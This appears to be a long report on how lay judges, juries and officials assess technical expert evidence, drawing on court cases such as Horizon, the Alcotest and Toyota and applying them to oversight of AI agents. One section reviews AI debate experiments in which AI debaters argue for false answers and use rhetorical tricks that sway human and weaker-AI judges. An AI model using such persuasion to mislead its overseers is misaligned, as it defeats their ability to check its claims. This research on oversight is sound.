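David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, had a similar disagreement in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline because of the danger to health. Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that the evidence was too weak. Nobody could say exactly how much of the lead in people's blood came from car exhaust. The court upheld the order five to four. Bazelon and Leventhal both voted with the majority but wrote separately about what a judge should do with such evidence.

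Bazelon thought scientific review by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". He wanted judges to concentrate on procedure and make sure the agency disclosed its evidence and assumptions, listened to its critics and explained its decision, so that scientists and the public could find mistakes.

Leventhal saw this as "abdication". Congress had given agencies broad powers on the assumption that courts would check how they used them, and he did not think a judge could do that without understanding the subject. He accepted that some judges would start out badly equipped, as they did in patent cases, but he expected them to learn the background they needed and then to show restraint about overruling the agency.

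Judge Skelly Wright's majority opinion was closer to Leventhal's view. Wright wrote that the more technical a case was, the harder judges had to work to understand the evidence. They needed that understanding to check whether the agency's decision was rational, not to make the decision themselves. This is easier than the task Hand described, because a reviewing judge can uphold an agency's choice without deciding which expert is right.

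If the official approved the hospital agent and the critic sued, a judge who followed Bazelon would ask whether the official had published the test results and answered the point about contradictory records. Checking this takes almost no knowledge of AI and would expose an official who had ignored the critic, though it might not expose one who had given a confident but meaningless answer. If the official replied that the agent had completed 10,000 tasks, a lay judge could see that this did not address the objection. If the official replied that the engineers had measured "robustness to distribution shift", or how well the agent copes with data unlike its training data, the judge would have to find out whether that measurement included contradictory records. So even a judge who reviews only the procedure needs some technical knowledge to tell whether an answer addresses the objection.

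Bazelon's approach also lost some of its legal force in 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Vermont Yankee*, a case about nuclear power, that judges could not make agencies follow more procedures than the law required. Judges can still require agencies to follow the procedures in the statute and to give a reasoned explanation for their decisions. But Leventhal's approach depends on how well the judge has learned the science, and a judge who has misunderstood it may confidently strike down a sound rule.

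### Interactional expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a field as its specialists do without being able to do the work. It falls between a layperson's knowledge and a practitioner's, which they call "contributory expertise." Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, though he did not do the physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other physicists in the field tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins.

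Reading is not enough to reach this level. As Dillon explains, Collins and Evans think specialists share much unwritten knowledge, which outsiders pick up only by spending time with them. If researchers have stopped trusting one of the tests used in papers on AI agents, an official who talks to them every week will probably find out, but one who only reads the papers may not, even after fifty of them.

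Collins and Evans also think that people judge experts more reliably if they have some of the relevant expertise themselves, since they can engage with what the expert says instead of going by appearance and manner. An overseer with interactional expertise could follow both sides of the hospital dispute, notice if a witness described a fringe opinion as standard, and ask the question the witness hoped to avoid. Interactional expertise is much more than Bazelon or Hardwig would ask of an overseer, but it requires less than a practitioner's training. An overseer who had it would probably still miss some faults that only people who build and test agents would notice.

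The physics test measured whether Collins could talk like a physicist, not whether he could tell which of two physicists was right. If specialists could not distinguish his answers from a practitioner's, jurors are unlikely to spot a fluent expert witness who has never worked in the field.

The main drawback is the time required. A judge with one AI case cannot spend years among engineers, or a juror even a week. Agency staff, secondees and members of a technical committee can spend that long because they deal with the same technology repeatedly. But like former patent examiners, they may pick up the field's blind spots, so they would still need to hear from critics outside the industry.

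## Which ways of presenting expert evidence help a lay decision-maker?

Lay people seem to do somewhat better when a well-informed opponent points to a specific flaw that they can check for themselves. Changing only the format of the testimony does little. Courts have tried changing how experts present their evidence because few overseers have time to learn a field by spending years among its specialists. For example, courts have had experts explain the technology before the argument starts, write down what they agree on, or answer questions side by side. Researchers have tested some of these procedures and have also run experiments in which AI systems play the experts.

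### What judges and jurors notice unaided

Many US states have adopted rules similar to the *Daubert* criteria for expert evidence. One criterion is whether a claim is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. For example, "This AI system misreads fewer than one invoice in a hundred" is falsifiable, but "This AI system is trustworthy" is not until somebody states what would count against it. Another criterion is the method's error rate.

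Error rates are easy to misread. Suppose a university uses software that catches 90% of essays written by AI and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 20 of 1,000 essays are by AI, the software flags 18 of them and about 10 honest essays, so more than a third of the students it flags are innocent. A judge who heard only the 1% figure might think a flagged student was almost certainly guilty.

Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 US state judges about these criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and only 4% clearly understood error rates. These results are 25 years old, and judges might do better with a lawyer's brief than in a survey. More recent evidence is more favourable to judges. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports that judges underestimate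 the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lay people, lawyers and some forensic practitioners do. Judges with more training also said they excluded a larger share of the evidence, although that does not show they excluded the right evidence.

Someone who can define an error rate may still fail to spot a bad study. Margaret Kovera, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, reviews experiments that tested this. In one, judges read about a psychologist who planned to testify in a workplace harassment case about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour. Some read about a sound version of the study, and others about a version that had no control group, had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or let the researcher's expectations influence the participants. The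 judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one.

Lawyers who saw the same material did no better. Whatever the quality of the study, 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, and they criticized the design of the sound version as often as that of the flawed ones. A judge could have learned nothing about the study from such objections. In other experiments, jurors missed the same flaws.

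These experiments concerned psychology, and lawyers with technical training might do better with evidence from their own technical field. A patent lawyer with a computer science degree would probably notice that a company had tested the wrong version of a model. But professionals also rely on reputation. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, cites work by de Roo and colleagues in which prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges struggled to recognize flawed forensic reports and scrutinized reports from well-known institutions less.

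### Cross-examination and opposing experts

The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to protect jurors from weak science that a judge let through. In the experiments Kovera reviews, a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group. It did not help when a study measured the wrong thing or when a psychological test was unreliable. This may be because a lawyer can point out a missing control group by asking what happened to people who were not exposed to the material, while the other flaws take longer to explain.

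Opposing experts often made things worse, because jurors who heard one expert criticize another came to doubt both and did not get better at telling good research from bad. The exception was an opposing expert who used a visual demonstration to show jurors the study's flaws and how they undermined its conclusion. General doubt also favours whichever side does not have the burden of proof, so a company defending a dangerous product may need only an expert who leaves the jury thinking that nobody really knows.

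Some of these experiments may underestimate real juries because the jurors never talked to each other. *Individual versus group decision making* describes a mock trial in which cross-examination that exposed the flaws in weak evidence made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, partly by making their deliberations more productive. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* found that signs of a study's quality had no effect on readers' judgments of guilt, but cautions that the readers saw short case summaries with no opposing argument and did not deliberate.

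### Tutorials and joint statements

Patent judges often hold a technology tutorial before claim construction, the stage where the parties argue about what the patent's claims mean. Lawyers or experts from each side explain how the invention works, sometimes with animations. The judge can ask elementary questions without appearing to favour a side, and each side can correct the other's explanation. The tutorial resembles the explanatory session in Japanese courts, but usually without neutral advisers.

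Good evidence on whether tutorials improve rulings is hard to find. The success of the visual demonstration with mock jurors is mildly encouraging, but that demonstration explained what was wrong with a particular study, whereas a tutorial explains how a technology works. The parties can use a tutorial to start arguing early, by choosing examples that suit their reading of the claims. A judge can limit this by asking both sides to explain the same example. Judges can also ask more questions during the testimony. *Utilization of Rules 614 and 706 in Fact-Finding* (Jurs, 2013) reports that 58% of 118 surveyed trial judges in Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota had questioned an expert themselves at least once.

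A joint statement reduces the number of things the judge has to understand. Ashfords' *Concurrent expert evidence*, a law firm's guide to English practice, explains that the experts exchange separate reports, then meet and write down what they agree on and what they still dispute. The judge receives this statement with an agreed agenda. In the dispute over the hospital's prescription agent, the experts might agree that it completed 10,000 simulated tasks without a dangerous mistake, and disagree only about whether the simulated records resembled real ones. The official could then ignore most of the engineering and ask how the simulated records were made.

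Two experts with the same industry ties can agree on something false, and their joint statement will then list it as agreed. A judge should ask what the agreed points are based on, at least when the outcome depends on them.

### Questioning experts together

In an ordinary trial, days or weeks can pass between the testimony of one side's expert and the other's. Concurrent evidence, also called "hot-tubbing", puts both experts in front of the judge at the same time. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Concurrent expert evidence hot tubbing recommended as optional procedure* (2012), the experts in a field take the oath together and the judge chairs a discussion between them. The experts can question each other, and the lawyers can join in when the judge allows it.

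Concurrent expert evidence, in which opposing experts testify together, developed in Australia and is common there in complex technical trials, such as pharmaceutical patent disputes, according to Judicature (2020). A lay judge can put one question to both experts and hear immediately whether they really disagree. An engineer can also notice an evasive answer that a cross-examining lawyer would miss.

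English courts tried concurrent evidence in a pilot scheme in Manchester, but the results were less informative than later descriptions suggest. Ashfords writes that the pilot found "time and quality benefits" and no evidence of significant disadvantages. According to Solicitors Journal, only three of the cases had reached trial when Hazel Genn, the law professor who evaluated the pilot, published an interim report in January 2012. Most of the others had settled. Three trials could not have revealed much about either benefits or disadvantages. The participants' views were mixed but broadly positive, and Genn recommended making the procedure available as an option. Four years later, Locke (2016) wrote in *Time to empty the tub?* that English experience was still relatively modest and that a recent trial had made him question whether the technique worked.

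Supporters of joint testimony hope that experts will exaggerate less beside a knowledgeable opponent. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested this by having clinicians and advanced doctoral students assess whether a defendant in a simulated case was criminally responsible. Some wrote a joint report and testified together, while others testified in the traditional way. In both formats, prosecution experts considered the defendant much more responsible than defence experts did, and the gap did not shrink as the case went on. Only 48 of the 93 participants reached the testimony stage, so the researchers could have missed a small improvement. They had also classed participants as prosecution or defence experts by their existing attitudes, so many of the disagreements may have reflected sincere bias, which a conversation in court is unlikely to remove.

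Concurrent evidence may not help lay listeners understand expert disagreement better. Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, presented an insanity case to 150 people from a jury pool. Those who heard the experts together understood the testimony no better than those who heard them separately, and the format did not affect their verdicts. Their existing attitudes to the insanity defence affected both their understanding and their verdicts. The experiment is a fairer test for juries than for judges, who can steer the discussion towards anything they have not understood. Australian courts do not use concurrent evidence in jury trials, according to the Civil Jury Project (2016) at New York University.

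### Science panels in the breast implant cases

In the 1990s, thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. The evidence came from several sciences, including epidemiology, immunology and toxicology. Two federal judges appointed panels of neutral scientists to help. Hooper, Cecil and Willging compared the results in *Neutral Science Panels* (2001).

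| | Oregon cases | National litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robert Jones | Sam Pointer |
| Number of cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Role of the scientists | Technical advisors | Court-appointed experts under Rule 706 |
| What they produced | Separate written reports | Videotaped testimony for later trials |
| Time | About four months | Three years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | More than $2 million |

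Jones began with a "science day", a tutorial the plaintiffs had requested. The manufacturers then asked him to exclude the plaintiffs' experts. At the hearing that followed, he heard both sides' experts in one field before moving to the next. His advisors covered immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology and biochemistry. After a plaintiff asked for more safeguards, he gave the advisors a written list of questions, communicated with them on the record and let the lawyers question them briefly about their reports. This made their role much closer to that of witnesses than the role of the advisors who spoke to other judges in private.

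The questions divided a huge dispute into smaller ones. For instance, Jones asked whether an expert's data supported the conclusion, and whether studies of typical diseases revealed anything about an atypical one. An overseer of AI could similarly ask whether tests of one version of a model reveal anything about the next. Three advisors found little support for the plaintiffs' experts. The epidemiologist thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally reasoned soundly, but Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds. Because the advisors wrote separate reports, the parties could see this disagreement, which a joint report might have hidden.

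Independent groups of scientists later examined related questions, and their findings were consistent with both panels' reports. Most court procedures are never checked this way. The agreement is better evidence of accuracy than a low reversal rate, because it comes from scientists rather than appeals judges. But it covers only two panels on one subject, and the later groups probably relied on much of the same published research as the panels.

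Hooper and colleagues recommend such panels only for extraordinary cases because of the cost, delay and difficulty of finding willing scientists. About half of the money spent on the panel in the national litigation paid for lawyers to represent the scientists. Even so, that panel cost less than $100 a case, compared with about $1,100 for the Oregon panel. Panels therefore make most sense when many disputes depend on one scientific question. Delay is a greater problem for AI, since a developer may replace the model in question several times before a three-year panel finishes.

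The scholar Sheila Jasanoff was sceptical of relying on appointed experts and panels. Her paper *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* criticizes such solutions as formulaic because they overlook the circumstances that determine what scientific evidence exists. A panel can review only the studies that somebody chose to carry out. If an AI developer has run most of the tests and published only the favourable results, even a panel of excellent scientists could agree on a misleading answer.

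### AI debate and consultancy

Researchers can seldom check whether a real verdict was correct. In experiments on AI debate and consultancy, they know the right answer and can give different people different kinds of testimony. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge questions it.

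Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results since then. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a long text. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When AI judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than having the judges answer alone.

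The 2026 experiment collected 507 human judgments. Each participant read two conflicting statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as the safety of "mirror life", and chose the one that seemed true. They then read arguments by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
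|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one person decides | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, a small group votes | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people correct their mistakes, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Consultancy did not help. But people who read debates had more mistakes to correct at the start than people who read a consultant, so the fairest comparison is between the final scores, which were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy. Judging by these percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

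In the last row, a more confident person's vote counts for more. If two people choose one answer with confidence scores of 40 and 50 out of 100, and a third chooses the other with a score of 95, the third person wins by 95 to 90. This worked because confident answers were more often correct in this experiment. In the pooled sample of people who read debates, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 74% of those with confidence scores of at least 75. Discussing the debate for a few minutes didn't help, whereas deliberation seemed to help the mock jurors who had heard a good cross-examination. Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results from individual judgments they had already collected, so nobody has yet tested these groups as working panels.

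### Rhetorical tricks

An honest debater may lose to a more persuasive one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this risk by asking 369 people to solve detective mysteries. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both debaters could use the whole story, but the participants read only the debate. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: framing its case around facts from its opening, adding unnecessary detail, using impressive jargon, or relying on a logical fallacy.

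The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, enough to raise its chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to nearly 59%. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points, and the experiment was too small to show that any one of the four tricks worked on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI models, so an average trick might have less effect.

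Fewer than half of the most confident participants chose the real culprit, and those who said they knew a lot about detective stories did no better than the rest. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a trick were less likely to agree with that side, but they were no better at finding the culprit, because the tricks were as likely to support the truth as a falsehood.

The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each of the four stories had a fixed order, so the stories where the truth came first may have been easier. If the effect is real, hearing experts together would reduce the delay between them but not remove the advantage of going first. A judge could alternate which expert speaks first from one issue to the next.

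Confidence was informative in one experiment but not in the other, perhaps because the questions differed. For the innocent suspect, Liu and colleagues chose the person whom earlier readers had most often wrongly blamed, so the obvious answer was often wrong. Weighting votes by confidence would probably not have helped there. A court usually can't know in advance whether the obvious answer in its case is similarly misleading, which is a good reason not to give extra weight to the most confident juror or board member.

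### When the judge is a weaker AI

Some overseers may prefer to have a cheap AI model judge the arguments of more capable ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

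Adding the critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that does not reward approving everything. The judge also approved fewer wrong solutions. In the programming tests, a second adviser defending its own solution did not provide the same benefit as a critic. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from further rounds of rebuttal.

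In the two combinations where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did much less of its own checking. In a sample of one judge's correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic. With a critic, it did so only 16% to 31% of the time and mostly summarized what the two sides had claimed. Elasky and colleagues warn that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. Carro's experiment also found mixed results for AI judges. One model's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debate, while another's appeared to fall from 85% to 79%. An overseer who wants to delegate to an AI judge would need to test that model on similar questions first.

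### How far the experiments apply to courts

The experiments with people are useful for comparing forms of argument, because the participants read similar material and the researchers know who was right, but the results are a poor guide to how accurate a court would be. A participant in the detective experiment could finish the main debate in little more than a minute, and earned $4.50 plus 50 cents for a correct answer. A judge can read hundreds of pages, demand a missing document and return to a confusing point the next day. A judge also has to give reasons, which may encourage more care.

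Real disputes are harder in other ways. Skilled lawyers have months to prepare and can adapt their arguments to a particular judge or jury, while the AI debaters had no information about the people they were trying to persuade. The questions also had settled answers, which experiments need to measure accuracy, whereas a dispute about a new AI model may depend on something no specialist has worked out. Debate cannot reveal an answer that neither side knows, although it may show the judge that the evidence is inadequate.

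The best human result, 65.3%, came from groups. An individual who is right 57.6% of the time still gets more than 40 cases in 100 wrong. Participants in the detective experiment were right only about half the time, as they would be by chance. These results support including an opponent when a lay person has to choose, but the presence of an opponent isn't enough reason to trust the choice.

### Why some opponents help more than others

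Mock jurors and AI judges both sometimes treated an opponent's criticism as another opinion instead of asking whether it was correct. The jurors did better when an expert showed them the flaw step by step, and the AI judges did better when they worked through the problem themselves. So an opposing expert should identify a particular mistake and show the decision-maker how to check it. For example, telling a hospital official "the company never tested the agent on contradictory records" is more useful than saying "the company's methods are unreliable", because the official can ask to see the list of tests.

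The opponent also needs to see the evidence. In the detective experiment, both debaters had the complete story, so neither could win by hiding part of it. A critic of an AI system who has read only the developer's published summary, not the test results and logs, may know little more than the judge, and in Elasky's tests a critic with no advantage over the judge did not help. None of these experiments gave one side more evidence than the other, so nobody has measured how much unequal access matters, though it probably matters a lot.

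A lay person can realistically check the experts' claims if the issues are narrowed first. The experts can start by agreeing on which version of the model they are discussing, who tested it and what the results were. The critic can then choose the most important flaw, and the developer's expert can respond to it directly. If the response depends on a disputed measurement, the overseer can order a new test, as the judge did in the school earthquake case, instead of deciding which expert sounds more convincing.

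## How have lay institutions found or missed faults in software?

In some software disputes, one side held all the evidence at first and the other gained access to it later. British courts convicted hundreds of people based on figures from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system without seeing its error records. A judge found the bugs once the Post Office had to disclose those records. Two American disputes, over a breath analyser in New Jersey and over Toyota's throttles, are less clear-cut. Across the three cases, giving capable examiners access to the evidence and having an opponent with a reason to look for faults seem to have mattered more than the decision-maker's technical skill. But in the Toyota case, even full access to the code did not settle what had happened.

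### Convictions based on Horizon

The Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon software across its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, generally had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from them and often prosecuted them.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. People could notice this rise without understanding software, but the Post Office could explain it as a better system catching more thieves.

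Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of a 1984 statute had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, but Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. After that, a defendant had to point to some sign of a fault before the prosecution had to prove anything about the computer. A sub-postmaster could see that the total on the screen was wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have explained why.

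Hiring an expert did not solve this problem. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, suggested several ways Horizon might have gone wrong but lacked the records to test them. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution, and the jury convicted Misra. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

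### The 2019 judgment

The change came from a civil case in which 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. The High Court held one trial on their contracts and another, in 2019, on Horizon's reliability. Mr Justice Fraser allowed each side one IT expert, Jason Coyne for the sub-postmasters and Robert Worden for the Post Office.

For his supplementary report, Coyne (2019) analysed records that McLachlan had lacked: support staff's tickets for reported problems, records of changes to the system, and logs of what staff with special access had done. A judge who could not have read Horizon's code could, with an expert to explain the jargon, read what Fujitsu's own staff had written about a bug when they found it.

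The experts also narrowed the dispute. The Post Office's opening submissions, later published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, refer to a table of 29 alleged bugs from a joint statement and to points the experts agreed on. The Post Office argued that a list of bugs proved little without evidence of how often they affected branch accounts. This was a fair point, since all large programs have bugs. Opus 2's *Horizons Issues* (2019), the official transcript, shows the Post Office's barrister still questioning Coyne on the fifteenth day of the trial.

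Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, that the original version of Horizon was not robust, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data without the sub-postmaster knowing. He examined the bugs one by one in a separate document, *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), which he said would keep an already long judgment from growing much longer. In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) concluded from the case that a party needs a realistic case and careful evidence. Green had led the sub-postmasters' legal team, so he was not a neutral observer, but the Court of Appeal later relied heavily on Fraser's findings.

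### The presumption today

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on changing the presumption. The ministry did not propose to abolish it, according to Mayer Brown, and warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow down trials. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. As of December 2026 the presumption still appears to be in force, with no announced decision on reform.

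Critics such as Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, have argued that the burden should shift to prosecutors and software developers to show that a system is reliable. The project also wanted prosecutors to treat the error rates of probabilistic tools, such as face recognition, as evidence that may help the defence. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cited news reports from August 2025 that a bug in the court service's own software had caused evidence to disappear or to appear missing.

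A narrower reform would require anyone who relies on a program to hand over its list of known faults before the presumption applies. This would take little work in a routine case, and it would have given McLachlan known faults to investigate first. It would help less with old software whose records no longer exist. Convictions linked to Capture, an accounting program the Post Office used before Horizon, were still in dispute in June 2026 (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

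### The Alcotest: a retired judge and two software firms

In New Jersey, a driver whose blood alcohol reaches 0.08% is guilty of drunk driving without further proof. The police estimate blood alcohol with the Alcotest, a breath analyser made by Draeger. Twenty drivers challenged the machine, and the state's Supreme Court appointed Michael Patrick King, a retired appeals judge, as special master to hear the evidence and report back. Hoens wrote the court's opinion in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008).

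Draeger at first refused to join the case or disclose the source code. King held four months of hearings without the code, with 11 witnesses for the state and two experts for the drivers. He relied on "black box" tests, in which someone gives the machine a sample of known alcohol concentration and checks the reading. In February 2007 he concluded that the Alcotest was generally reliable. Hoens thought this method had considerable merit, since a machine that keeps giving the right answer probably works. But when Draeger later joined, the court sent the case back to King so that the drivers could have the code examined.

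The court wanted one independent software firm to do this. The two sides could not agree on one, and King told the court that he was not well equipped to choose, so each side hired its own. According to *Analysis of the Alcotest 7110 MKIII-C Breathalyzer Source Code* (djtechnocrat blog, 2009), the drivers' firm, Base One Technologies, wanted the police to stop using the machine until someone had reviewed the software against proper standards. Draeger's side dismissed most of the criticisms as matters of style. King heard ten more days of testimony.

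The review found one error that could produce a false result. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, with infrared light and with a fuel cell, and reports the lowest acceptable reading. If the first two breaths give results too far apart, the operator takes a third breath sample, which makes six readings. The program set aside memory for only four, so it could lose the second fuel-cell reading.

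Suppose a driver's readings are as follows:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.095% | 0.094% |
| Second | 0.081% | 0.079% |
| Third | 0.082% | 0.081% |

The second and third breaths agree closely enough to count, so the machine should take the lowest reading, 0.079%, and shorten it to 0.07%. If it loses that reading, it takes the next lowest, 0.081%, and reports 0.08%, which makes the driver guilty. Black-box tests could easily miss this fault because it occurs only when there is a third breath and the lost reading is the lowest.

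Bruce Geller, Draeger's own expert, found the error, and Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible, admitted it. The printed reports still listed all six readings, so the court ordered the state to recalculate every result that was based on three breaths.

Near the end of his testimony, Shaffer also revealed an adjustment for the fuel cell's age that both firms had missed. A fuel cell reacts more slowly and reads too low as it ages, so the program raised the cell's reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two methods, although Draeger had advertised the methods as "completely independent". The court accepted the adjustment as sound science but required technicians to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year.

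In March 2008 the court ruled that the Alcotest was reliable, subject to certain conditions. Draeger had to fix the memory error, restore a disabled feature that shut the machine down after a catastrophic error, and offer training to defence lawyers. The state had to give detailed notice of software changes, and each printout had to show which version had produced it. The court also rejected a change that had doubled the permitted disagreement between readings. In his first report, before anyone had seen the code, King had recommended reversing that change.

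Reliable software did not guarantee reliable test results, because the results also depended on how officers calibrated the machines, which no review of the code could have revealed. According to Courthouse News, an indictment later accused a police officer of calibrating machines without the required thermometer while certifying that he had followed the procedure. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that skipping the thermometer step undermined the machine's reliability. More than 20,000 test results came into question.

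### Toyota: the regulator calls NASA

In the early 2000s Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and engine with sensors, wires and software. Some drivers reported that their cars sped up on their own. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened four inquiries between 2003 and 2006 and concluded each time that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. It later found that floor mats could trap the pedal and that some pedals stuck. Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles.

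Suspicion of the electronics remained. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* describes NHTSA's early electronic tests as limited. NHTSA staff had fed electrical signals into one car and held a strong magnet near the throttle. After a crash near San Diego killed four people in 2009, members of Congress questioned whether the agency could investigate electronics at all. In March 2010, NHTSA asked NASA for help.

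The NASA team included specialists in software, electronics and human behaviour. According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), the team had unrestricted access to Toyota's designs, engineers and source code. The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools and built models of the throttle software. It also took six cars whose owners had complained and exposed them to radio interference well above certification levels. None of the cars accelerated in these tests.

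The engineers did identify two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without storing a fault code. The first required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. In a defective pedal from another car whose owner had complained, the engineers found a tin whisker, a hair-like metal crystal, that had caused a partial short circuit of the kind that could be the first fault. But electrical measurements on the six test cars showed no sign of such faults, and if they were common, repair records should have contained many more warning codes. The second was a software failure that the car's monitoring system did not detect. The engineers searched the code for a path to such a failure and found none.

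NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large accelerations, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was much less careful. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying there was "no electronic-based cause" for the high-speed incidents, "Period."

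Other evidence also suggested driver error. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes inspections of cars after reported incidents in 2010. The inspections, which included data from onboard recorders, indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake or had braked only at the last moment, except in one case where a pedal was trapped. Complaints also rose with publicity, and NASA saw no general jump in them when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.

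Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consulting firm that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to see how the agencies reached their conclusions. It also objected to the agencies' use of repair records to play down the tin whiskers.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their review in 2012. According to Electronic Design's *Accelerating the study of potential automotive electronics failures*, the review's message was that NHTSA was ill-equipped to detect problems with car electronics. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the review committee's chair, Louis Lanzerotti, nevertheless thought it "unrealistic" to expect the agency to employ people with all the necessary knowledge. The committee recommended a standing panel of outside experts in software, electronics and human factors.

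The review also described a limit that more engineers would not have removed. To prove a safety defect, NHTSA has to show that a substantial number of failures have happened or are likely to. Its investigators therefore looked for signs of actual failures and did not try to explore every way the electronics could fail. An injured driver's lawyer, by contrast, asks what happened in one car on the day of the accident.

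### The Bookout trial

An Oklahoma jury considered that question in October 2013. Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry, the model year NASA had studied most closely, when it crashed in 2007. She was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout said the car had sped up and she could not stop it, while Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal.

The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had worked with a team that studied Toyota's code in a secure room for well over a year. He testified that a small corruption of the computer's memory could stop one of the program's main tasks and leave the throttle open, and that the safety features would not reliably catch it. He also said the main processor's memory lacked the error correction that Toyota had said it had. If he was right, NASA's engineers had relied on a wrong description of the hardware despite their unrestricted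 access.

The jury held Toyota responsible and awarded $3 million. The two sides settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

The verdict does not establish that software caused the crash. Barr had shown how it could have, but nobody had found a trace of that failure in Bookout's car. Such a failure may have left no trace, because according to NASA the 2005 Camry's recorder stored no data from before a crash, and the car could not preserve the state of its software. Jurors in a civil case need only think an explanation more likely than not, and these jurors did not have to explain their reasoning. The cause of the unexplained accelerations remains disputed.

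### Did access and an opponent decide these cases?

| Dispute | Who lacked technical knowledge | What examiners could see | Who examined the software | What exposed or settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon prosecutions | Defendants, juries and most lawyers | Few or no error records | Rarely anyone for the defence | Guilty pleas and convictions, many of them wrong |
| Horizon civil trial | The judge, partly | Error records, change records and access logs | One expert for each side | A judgment that examined the bugs one by one |
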